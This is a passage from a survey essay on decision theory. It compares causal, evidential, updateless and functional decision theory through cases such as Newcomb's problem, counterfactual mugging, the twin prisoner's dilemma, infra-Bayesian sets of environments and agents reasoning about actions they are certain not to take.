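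But a CDT agent can also benefit from ignorance. The researcher with the virus has no reason to threaten an agent that never reads its messages.

For an updateless agent, new information only adds to the available policies, because the agent can still choose to ignore it. The best policy therefore can't get worse unless someone reacts to the agent's looking, for example by emptying box B if it peeks. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion of Martín Soto's LessWrong essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. In his view, an updateless agent learns like any other and responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing something.

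### Acting against what one now knows

The obvious objection is that an agent who has seen tails knows it isn't in the heads branch, yet pays $100 for the sake of that branch. Barnett accepts that this looks irrational and admits to having no compelling argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. The defence is indirect and uses a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent stranded in a desert and will take it home only if she expects it to pay a reward afterwards, and the agent can't lie convincingly.

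Suppose paying the reward lowers the agent's utility by 1,000 and staying in the desert lowers it by 1,000,000. An agent that conditions on being home would compare −1,000 for paying with 0 for not paying, and would keep its money. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves it in the desert. An agent that doesn't condition on being home compares −1,000 for paying with −1,000,000 for not paying. It would pay, so the driver takes it home.

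This is a good argument for being able to give reliable assurances, but it doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging. Someone who pays the driver is better off than if they had been the sort of person who refuses, whereas someone who pays after tails is $100 worse off, since the coin would have landed tails regardless.

A modeller could therefore compromise by conditioning on facts that don't depend on the agent's policy, such as the coin toss, but not on observations that do, such as the rescue, the blackmailer's message or the contents of box B. An agent that follows this rule pays the driver, refuses both blackmailers, takes one box after looking, and keeps its $100 after tails. The rule isn't fully stable, because before the toss, if the prize is $10,000, the agent would pay up to $4,950 to bind itself to handing over the $100 after tails.

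Many causal theorists deny that any of these cases shows a mistake in conditioning. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz sets out the standard view with an example of a man whose blackmailer knows about an indiscretion. Exposure would hurt him more than paying, so he pays. He would be better off if he were irrational and the blackmailer knew it, because she would leave him alone. On this view, that advantage doesn't make it rational to refuse once she has made the demand.

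*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that theories like FDT are about what to commit to, and so don't compete with CDT and EDT. That removes some of the disagreement, but an agent that never made a commitment must still decide whether to pay when it faces the demand.

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend standard decision theory in another way. They suggest that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that an agent with a binding option faces a different decision problem, and doing well there is no excuse for doing badly here. The excuse would work if every theory failed without binding, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't. Its agent follows the strategy s that maximises *cohesive expected utility*:

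CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and the colon marks supposition without specifying which supposition rule to use. This is close to UDT1.1, except that Meacham doesn't treat the agent as an algorithm.

Some people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences and not by its current ones. Meacham answers that they are assuming the point at issue, that being reasonable means maximising expected utility with current credences. The agent's current credences also matter, because the strategy s can prescribe different acts for different credences. This seems a fair reply to the charge that the agent ignores its evidence. But Meacham rests the theory on how plausible its verdicts are, and people disagree about its verdict in counterfactual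 mugging.

Agents who condition need not be dynamically inconsistent, though supporters of updatelessness often say they are, since they want to pay before the toss and not after it. As one participant in the discussion of Soto's essay noted, a sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse, never plans to pay, and so never abandons a plan. Dai replied that such an agent still fails another test, because before hearing how the coin landed it would turn itself into an agent that pays, if it could. Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, calls a theory *self-recommending* if its way of choosing is among the best by its own standards. Neither EDT nor CDT is always self-recommending. That would be a nice feature, but a causal theorist who thinks irrationality can be advantageous has no reason to insist on it.

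An updateless agent also shouldn't assume it has made commitments it may not have made. In an example Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, with a $100 discount if the agent registered last year. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. But the agent can't remember whether it registered. If its credence that it did is p, joining is worth 100p − 50, so it should join only if p is above one half. Barnett gets this result by letting the policy cover only the present choice and holding p fixed whether or not the agent joins.

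### Which prior, and what it leaves out

Suppose two updateless agents face counterfactual mugging with a prize of $10,000 and a payment of $100. Before the toss, one gave heads a probability of 50% and the other gave it 0.5%. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 for the first and 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50 for the second. When both see the coin land tails, the first pays and the second refuses. Shared evidence often brings together the choices of agents who condition on it, even if their priors differ, but a difference in priors can affect updateless agents' choices indefinitely.

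Meacham considers three candidates for the prior: the agent's first actual credences, which seem an arbitrary choice; the credences it ought to have with no evidence, which Meacham prefers; and the initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation. Barnett objects that using credences without evidence discards relevant facts, and that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time, not from less knowledge. Barnett's agent therefore uses its current credences and leaves out only what it has observed since its policy came into existence. This seems to make that date oddly important. If the coin landed tails just before a programmer finished the agent's code, the agent should keep its $100, but if it landed tails just afterwards, the agent should pay.

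In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto mainly worries about interactions between agents. Letting an action depend on new information helps an agent respond well, but it can also let others exploit the agent. The agent has to use its prior to decide how much dependence to allow, before it has learned whether that much is wise.

Suppose two agents are bargaining. If one stands firm and the other gives way, the firm one gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both stand firm, they get nothing. An agent that gives way to firm opponents gets 1, because an opponent who predicts this will stand firm. An updateless agent that is 90% sure its opponent would give way expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from a policy of standing firm whatever it sees. If both agents start with this prior, both stand firm and get nothing. Either could have got 1 by giving way in response to evidence that the other would stand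 firm. People on LessWrong use the term *commitment race* for the rush to commit before the other side does.

A prior can also omit something that later happens, leaving the agent with no earlier evaluation of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* allows an agent to revise its policy when it becomes aware of possibilities it had overlooked. Soto thinks this may help agents find safer partial commitments, but that the trade-off remains because the agent's present prior still determines which commitments look safe. A defender of the proposal answers that if the agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, stopping can be the right choice under the proposal itself, and that without such a reason, expecting harm would be arbitrary.

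Another contributor to the discussion proposes that agents not condition on their observations but still learn from their own calculations, so that thinking clearly never puts them at a disadvantage. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation, and also doubts that all other agents would give up the advantages of crossing it.

Dai has also become less confident, and reports in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* being "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". One reason is that people seem to have indexical values, meaning that what they care about depends on who and where they are. Before the toss, someone might care equally about how they fare after heads and after tails, but once the coin lands tails they might care only about the world they are in. UDT uses a single utility function that observations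 never change, so it cannot represent this shift, and Dai doesn't know how it should handle people with such values.

Dai also raises a problem about mixed populations. Suppose random pairs of agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that 90% of the agents follow UDT, the rest follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. The UDT agents cooperate, because they would get only 1 if they all defected, and they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The CDT agents can therefore argue, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that they end up richer.

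## Dependence through predictors, copies and shared computations

The UDT agents in that mixed population cooperate because their choices are correlated. The simplest case has two players who run the same deterministic program and know that they do. They play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating, for the same payoffs as before.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
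| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the agent's credence that the other player cooperates. Intervening on her own action doesn't change p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is. But the players are identical programs and can't choose differently here, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should cooperate.

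Cooperating can be better even if the other player doesn't always match the agent's action. Suppose the other player matches it with probability m, whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating then has expected utility 2m, and defecting has m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better if m is above 75%. If m is 80%, for example, cooperating has expected utility 1.6 and defecting has 1.4.

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma against a twin is Newcomb's problem with the twin's action in place of the prediction. Many causal theorists accept the parallel and conclude that one should defect. Under CDT, an agent should rewrite itself to cooperate if it is about to be copied, but not once the copy exists, just as it should commit to one-boxing only before the prediction is made.

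A causal graph can show why the actions match, because the shared program causes both. But do(action) deletes the arrow from the program to one action and leaves the other arrow in place, so it describes a world where one machine has malfunctioned. An arrow from one action to the other would survive the deletion, but it would wrongly show one player affecting the other. An ordinary causal graph cannot express the constraint that the two actions must match.

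Ignoring such a link can leave CDT without a stable answer. In *Death in Damascus*, a case from Gibbard and Harper, Death perfectly predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and goes there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Let q be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. If she evaluates each option by intervening on her choice, staying is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000 × q − 1,000. Fleeing looks better when she expects to stay, because q is then close to 1, but staying looks better when she expects to flee. The two are equal only at q = 0.5005. If she instead lets Death's location follow her choice, she dies either way and may as well stay and save the $1,000.

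### A node for the policy

One repair moves the intervention back to something that causes both actions. Barnett adds a node for the agent's policy, with an arrow to her action, and picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × U(o)

The policy settles the action with certainty, and anything else downstream of the policy changes too.

The verdict then depends on which physical object the node represents. Barnett chooses the earliest thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is the original source code, even if it was handwritten. Suppose a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. The whiteboard text is the policy node, and changing it changes both machines. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates. If the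 professor instead asks only for an agent that uses the student's favourite decision theory, and the two students independently come up with the same algorithm, the node is one student's design, which has no influence on the other's. Cooperating is again worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects.

Barnett's reason is that the independent students might have produced different algorithms, but both machines know that the students didn't. It seems odd that two pairs of identical machines, facing identical payoffs, should act differently because of how their designers got their ideas.

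*Mechanised causal graphs* add policy nodes systematically. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) takes them from earlier work, including a study of causality in games by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Every ordinary variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. An action's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism of the prediction, so intervening on the rule changes the prediction but intervening on the action doesn't.

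The extra nodes also help to define problems properly. In the *transparent* version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in box B before she chooses. If the prediction is about her action, she can falsify it by taking only B when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, and the graph has a loop from action to prediction and back. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making the prediction depend on her decision rule. The predictor fills B if he expects her to take only B *on seeing it full*, and he can be right about this whatever rule she follows.

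In the three authors' causal graph for the twins, the rule node represents what the agent's own copy of the source code compiles to. Intervening on that node doesn't affect the twin, so the agent defects. Barnett would put the node one step earlier, at the shared code, and the agent would then cooperate. Both theories intervene on a policy in a purely causal graph, so "policy-based CDT" doesn't determine what to do against a copy until the modeller specifies what the node represents.

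### A node for the output of a function

A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, since buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Functional decision theory treats the agent's decision procedure like the sum. It chooses the action a that maximises

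Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of causal and logical dependences, and x is what the agent has observed. Inside the formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a node in G. The agent doesn't need to know the node's value in order to reason about it. To evaluate an action, she

1. finds the node for her own function's output on her present input;
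2. sets that node to the action;
3. recalculates everything downstream, including the actions of copies and any predictions based on a model of her;
4. leaves everything else as it was.

Against a twin, FDT assigns 2 to cooperating and 1 to defecting in both whiteboard stories. In the kitten case, the parasite doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so the probability of infection is 0.5 whether or not the agent pets the kitten. Petting is then worth −4 and not petting −5, so FDT recommends petting. It still recommends taking one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as an answer to the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT.

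An observation changes which node the agent sets, and she does not use it to rule out worlds. Suppose she sees that the transparent box B is full, the predictor is 99% accurate, and she would take both boxes if B were empty. She sets her output for the input "full":

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she takes one box. She can see the million dollars, yet she supposes that it would probably not be there if she took both.

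MacDermott and colleagues separate this refusal to condition from the wider notion of dependence.

| Theory | Supposition | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on action and observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on action, condition on observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
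| Updateless EDT | Condition on rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on rule, in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The twins see nothing before they choose, so updatelessness makes no difference to them. They cooperate only if the supposition rule connects their choices.

Exact copies are rare, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the same reasoning to cover people who merely think alike. In one example, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote. A CDT agent votes if her credence that the other nine will vote is above 0.1%, so Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the difference when they say that CDT agents stay at home unless they are already convinced the others will vote. But CDT gives her no reason to start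 with that credence, because "everyone votes" and "nobody votes" would each prove true if all ten agents expected it.

### Conditioning on what the code outputs

Dai prefers to do without a graph. On his approach, the agent conditions on a mathematical statement of the form "source code X outputs y" and maximises

Σ P(o | "X outputs y") × U(o)

This requires probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. For example, someone can know every line of a program without knowing what it will print. This kind of uncertainty is usually called *logical uncertainty*.

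Conditioning on a statement about code specifies what "I" refers to in "I cooperate". With a graph, the modeller has to mark one node as the agent and find all its copies. With conditioning, the twin's action changes with the agent's if the agent's probabilities connect the two programs' outputs, whatever language the twin's program is written in. The connection can also be partial. If an opponent matches the agent 80% of the time, an FDT modeller has to draw a second node for whatever makes it deviate, while a good distribution over mathematical statements would already give a match 80% probability.

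But conditioning may bring back correlations that FDT leaves out. Suppose the agent knows its own code but can't tell whether code like this pets kittens until it finishes the calculation. If infected agents usually have kitten-petting code, learning the output is evidence of infection, and the values are again −7 and −2. If the agent already knows how common its exact code is among the infected, the output gives no further evidence of infection, and the agent pets the kitten. MacDermott and colleagues think Dai intends his theory to use the same dependences as FDT, and they classify the two together. They also suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

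### What else changes when a computation changes?

Randomised trials can supply the probabilities for CDT, and for updateless CDT if the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of actions. Predictors must not anticipate the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe a suitable experiment for FDT, even in principle, because no one has found a way to make every instance of a function return something other than its actual output.

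An agent that supposes its own program gives a different output must also decide which other programs' outputs would change. The output of an exact copy should change too. It is less clear what should happen to a disguised version in another language, or to a program that models the agent badly, and an accurate description of the world in terms of molecules doesn't identify which parts are algorithms. Arithmetic raises the same problem. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, it is unclear whether 6289 + 1048 would become 7338 or stay at 7337. If the rest of arithmetic adjusts, contradictions soon appear everywhere. If nothing else adjusts, two calculators that compute 6288 + 1048 by different routes no longer agree.

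Barnett objects that the supposition is a contradiction, since a function can't have two outputs for one input, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account, and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. This comparison helps while the agent doesn't know what it will do. It helps less when the agent has nearly finished deciding, and the problem gets worse when the agent can prove which action it won't take.

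Barnett's solution is to suppose that the agent had a different procedure, which is false but not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea because the predictor studied the agent's actual function. The agent would also have to imagine the predictor studying the replacement, and that requires the same theory of dependence as before. Barnett can answer that causation accounts for the dependence when the predictor read the agent's source code, because different code would have led to a different reading. So a policy node avoids impossible suppositions only where a causal path exists, and there is none between the independently designed twins.

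Defenders of FDT also say that CDT has the same problem, because a deterministic agent can take only one action and CDT requires it to imagine taking others. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that CDT holds fixed how things depend on the act, but not the whole initial state of the world, so it never has to suppose that the past determines one act while the agent performs another. This seems right, since imagining a different act may require a slightly different past but not different mathematics.

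### Bombs, fathers and calculators

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known objection to functional decision theory (FDT). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × 1,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, against $100 for taking Right. FDT therefore recommends Left, even though the agent can see that it will kill her.

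In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make his life miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Schwarz refereed the FDT paper and calls this sort of recommendation "insane".

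Supporters mostly accept the verdicts. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* says that a simple expected-value calculation favours having the children.

Both cases depend on ignoring an observation, as counterfactual mugging does, and updateless CDT would also take the box with the bomb. So neither case is an argument against letting a twin's action vary with the agent's own. A modeller who wants an agent that cooperates with copies and avoids the bomb can use the updateful version of FDT in the table, but that agent will find the box empty in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

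MacAskill's other objections do concern shared computation. Suppose a physical trait makes people take one box and also, by some mindless process, puts money in box B. FDT treats this like the parasite case and takes both boxes. Suppose instead that someone looks at the trait and fills the box accordingly. If this person counts as a predictor, FDT takes one box. We can construct a series of cases between these two, in which the process that fills the box becomes slightly more like a predictor each time, and FDT's recommendation has to switch somewhere in the series.

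MacAskill also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if the foreign convention is the opposite of ours. Physics alone doesn't determine which reading is right, yet FDT's advice may depend on it. This seems the most serious of the objections for anyone who has to write down the graph. It matters less to Dai's approach, which needs only a known relation between the two outputs, whether or not they count as the same.

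For a world like ours, Schwarz suggests building a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If she values the other's payoff at w times her own, she cooperates whenever w is above one half, without any need for twins or logical graphs. But she also cooperates with a stranger who is certain to defect, and gets 0. Changing the utilities can make her cooperate with a twin, but it doesn't make her treat the twin differently from the stranger.

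### Fair problems and the limit of policies

A mind reader might reward only agents who choose an option *because* it comes first in the alphabet. Two agents who would act identically in every situation could then receive different amounts of money. A formula that assigns values to policies gives both agents the same value, so it can't represent the difference between them, whatever the utilities are.

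Even without mind readers, an outcome can depend on more than the agent's policy. Soares and Fallenstein mention a machine that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A fast program and a slow one can have the same policy, but only the slow one risks damage. The modeller could list programs as options instead of policies, but the agent would then need a way to become a program other than the one making the choice.

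Yudkowsky and Soares set aside problems that reward or punish agents for using a particular decision procedure. They informally call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor responds to whether the agent will take one box, not to her reasons. They report that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

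This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the outcome depends only on the policy, expected utility is some function V(π), and a theory that chooses the policy with the highest V cannot do worse than any other by that measure. The hard parts are finding V and showing that a rational agent should still maximise it after seeing what is in the boxes. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis thought that Newcomb's problem is set up so that rational agents do worse. A causal theorist could just as well call a problem fair only if the action's causal effects are all that matter, and CDT would never lose on a problem that is fair in that sense.

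The definition also lets in cases Yudkowsky and Soares want to exclude. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a particular FDT agent, Fiona, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare Fiona's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they admit they don't know how to convert one problem into the other in general.

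A game from Vladimir Slepnev, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss, shows how much the restriction may leave out. A human and a program that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each gets the number they wrote, and otherwise they get nothing. The human has heard that the program is a superb predictor, so she writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1. If she would have written 5 against a program that always writes 5, she is responding to the program's policy, and a better policy would have earned it more. But if she writes 9 purely because of the program's reputation for prediction, she is responding to how it decides, and no policy could have earned it more than 1. When people bargain, they respond to the other side's reputation both for what it does and for how it decides.

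### Representing a predictor by a set of environments

Learning algorithms usually assume that the environment responds to actions and that the probability of each observation depends only on what has happened so far. A predictor breaks this assumption because the environment then responds to the policy. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions and ranks policies by their lowest expected utility over the set.

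For the twins, the set contains one environment where the other player cooperates and one where he defects. The worst case is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so an agent who maximises the worst case still defects. To prevent this, an additional rule gives the agent an unlimited reward, called Nirvana, whenever her action contradicts the prediction built into an environment.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Worst case |
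|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | Nirvana | 2 |
| Defect | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The minimum never falls on an environment that leads to Nirvana, so it always falls on the one where the players match. The agent therefore cooperates, even though each individual environment depends only on actions. The modeller doesn't need a policy node or a supposition about impossible arithmetic, but she still has to know which combinations to mark as contradictions.

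Handling observations requires each element of the set to be a distribution, possibly scaled down, with a constant added. After an observation, the constant includes the utility that the policy would have earned in the branches that the observation rules out. The agent can therefore update and still pay in counterfactual mugging, because the prize after heads remains in the calculation.

The method fails when a prediction concerns something that never happens. In the transparent-boxes problem with a perfect predictor, B is empty in the environment where he expects the agent to take both boxes. She never sees B full there, so she cannot contradict him. If she takes both boxes whenever B is empty, she gets $1,000 in that environment. Her worst case is therefore $1,000 whether she would take one box or both on seeing B full, so the formula cannot distinguish the two policies.

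The difficulty disappears if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If B is full by mistake 1% of the time, a one-boxer in the wrong environment has a 1% chance of Nirvana, so the minimum no longer selects that environment. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures that FDT gives. Kosoy and Appel call the dependences that the basic method can represent *pseudocausal*. In these, the environment may depend on what the policy would do in a situation only if that situation has some chance of arising. They extend the method to other cases by giving impossible observations an infinitesimal probability. The extended method still evaluates policies, so it gives the fast program and the overheating one the same value.

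## Actions the agent is certain not to take

Impossible observations cause trouble for infra-Bayesianism, and impossible actions cause similar trouble for conditioning. The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

and it is undefined when the action has probability zero. Suppose an agent can take $60 or $100, and has worked out from its own source code that it will take the $60. Taking the $100 then has probability zero, so its expected utility is 0/0. The agent can evaluate the choice it is going to make, but it has nothing to compare that choice with.

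Most models avoid the problem by placing the agent outside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning, points out that an agent in such a model never has to reason about itself. But an agent that is part of a deterministic world and has an accurate enough description of it can predict its own action. Every other action then has probability zero, as Soares and Fallenstein observe.

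### The cosmic-ray case

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost always takes a worse action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. They use this example to answer the objection that an agent should never be completely certain what it will do.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose a routine job earns 60 and a better job earns 100. There is a one-in-a-million chance that a ray has damaged the agent, and repairing the damage costs 70. A damaged agent always takes the better job, and an undamaged one always takes the routine job. Conditioning gives

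- Routine job: 60
- Better job: 100 − 70 = 30

The arithmetic is correct, because every agent that takes the better job is damaged. So the agent takes the routine job, which keeps the correlation in place. But taking the better job does not cause any damage. Under intervention, the better job is worth 100 − 0.000001 × 70 = 99.99993, and the routine job is worth 59.99993.

In the kitten case, an agent that noticed its own urge could condition on it and choose well. Here, more self-knowledge makes the problem worse. If the agent checks its hardware and finds no damage, the event "undamaged and takes the better job" has probability zero, so the formula is undefined again.

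### Repairs and their prices

Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that is possible in that state. Otherwise the agent could not condition on the action. They acknowledge that this doesn't match how their agents behave, because the agents follow deterministic policies but model their own actions as uncertain.

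This requirement guarantees that the formula has a value, but not that the value is sensible. The result depends on how likely an undamaged agent is to take the better job, compared with the chance of damage.

| Chance that an undamaged agent takes the better job | Probability of damage, given the better job | Value of the better job |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.999 | 30.07 |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 65 |
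| One in a thousand | 0.001 | 99.93 |

The better job has the higher expected utility only if the probability in the first column is above about 0.75 in a million. A modeller who adds a tiny probability just to avoid dividing by zero can easily choose one smaller than that.

An agent that deliberately explores sometimes picks an action at random, so every action has an actual nonzero probability. If it explores often enough, most agents that take the better job are undamaged. But it must keep taking actions it believes are worse. Once it prefers the better job, taking the routine one 0.1% of the time loses an average of 0.04 per decision. If the alternative would lose 1,000,000, exploring at the same rate loses an average of 1,000 per decision. The results of acting at random may also differ from the results of acting on purpose.

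Another repair treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. *Popper functions*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, work this way. They must obey the product rule

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

If P(B | C) is zero, both sides of the equation P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C) are zero, whatever the value of P(A | B and C). An agent certain to take the $60 can therefore have a definite credence about what would follow if it took the $100. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek favours treating conditional probabilities as basic, partly because the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even when the proposition has no unconditional probability.

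But the product rule doesn't determine the new values. The agent could coherently expect to receive nothing if it took the $100, so the modeller has to justify the number in some other way. Popper functions also don't change the cosmic-ray case, because the better job has a positive probability there and the product rule still fixes its value at 30.

Intervention never divides by the probability of the action, because it deletes the action's own factor from the joint distribution. It does use P(outcome | hidden state, action), which the joint distribution doesn't determine for an action with probability zero, so the causal model has to specify how the outcome responds to the action. The model also needs a single node for the action, and Soares and Fallenstein say this node may be hard to identify when an agent runs on several machines.

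### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should assign no probabilities to the options it is choosing among. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates this strong thesis from a weaker one, which forbids only probabilities of zero and one.

Spohn argues that an agent's bets on her own actions don't reveal how probable she thinks those actions are. Bets on events such as rain can reveal this, since someone who thinks rain is 70% likely should pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. But suppose an agent prefers B to A, and would switch to A only for a net gain above 4. She accepts a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because she can do A and gain 5. She rejects a bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6, although the odds are the same,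 because a gain of 2 is too small to make her switch.

Rabinowicz agrees that the agent has no betting rate for action A, but says this doesn't mean she has no probability for it. Offering her a bet changes how likely she is to do A, so the bet can't measure how likely A was before. Hájek gives a similar example that involves no choice between options. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

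Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that such probabilities would leave principles of choice with nothing to do:

1. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, has probabilities for both, and uses them as betting rates.
2. She can accept a bet on a and also do a, so she should pay any price up to the full prize.
3. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1, and she is certain that she will do a.
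4. An option that she is certain not to take is not available to her.
5. So a is her only available option, and the principle "choose the best" rules nothing out.

Rabinowicz objects to step 2. A driver may be willing to change lanes and accelerate but unwilling to accelerate without changing lanes, and an agent may likewise want the bet only if she is sure to do a. Levi answers that taking the bet and doing a is a single option under her control, which rules out any doubt about whether she will do a. Hájek rejects step 4, because someone who is certain to order red wine is still able to order white. This seems the stronger objection, since an agent may need to compare the white wine with the red to confirm that red is the right choice.

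Levi says the thesis rules out Jeffrey's theory, which gives every proposition an unconditional probability, and the assumption that choosing a whole policy is equivalent to choosing step by step. It also rules out a standard argument in game theory that gives each player prior probabilities for everyone's actions, including their own. Hájek adds that, under the thesis, an agent who expects a twin to choose as she does could not have a credence about the twin's choice either.

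Levi also thinks the thesis removes the conflict over Newcomb's problem, but that depends on how the modeller states the predictor's accuracy. If 99% is the probability of a correct prediction given each choice, EDT needs no probability for the choice. If 99% is also the probability of each choice given the matching prediction, Rabinowicz's method of solving for the unconditional probabilities applies. Let p be the probability of taking one box and q the probability that the predictor expects it. Then

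p = 0.01 + 0.98q and q = 0.01 + 0.98p

so p must be exactly one half. A modeller who accepts the thesis can therefore give the accuracy in the first direction but not in both.

Spohn also argues that probabilities for options have no use, since an agent chooses the option she likes best however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz replies that she can use them to identify options that deserve little thought, and that they explain the instability in *Death in Damascus*, where expecting to stay makes fleeing look better. James Joyce agrees with Spohn that these probabilities shouldn't affect an option's value, but thinks they help to explain how deliberation produces action. As an option A comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence helps to bring that decision about. While deliberating, she may ignore other evidence about what she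 is likely to do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the dispute is largely about words. Frank Ramsey would have used "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief. Ramsey also held that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. A version of EDT can therefore survive the strong thesis by treating conditional probabilities as basic, but it still needs the right ones. For example, an agent with no probability for taking the better job may still think that taking it would be a sign of damage, and value it at 30.

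### The five-and-ten problem

Joyce's agent may ignore evidence about her own choice, but it is less clear how an agent could ignore something it has proved. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines Vladimir Slepnev's model of an agent that knows its own program and the program that computes its utility. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this utility", and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

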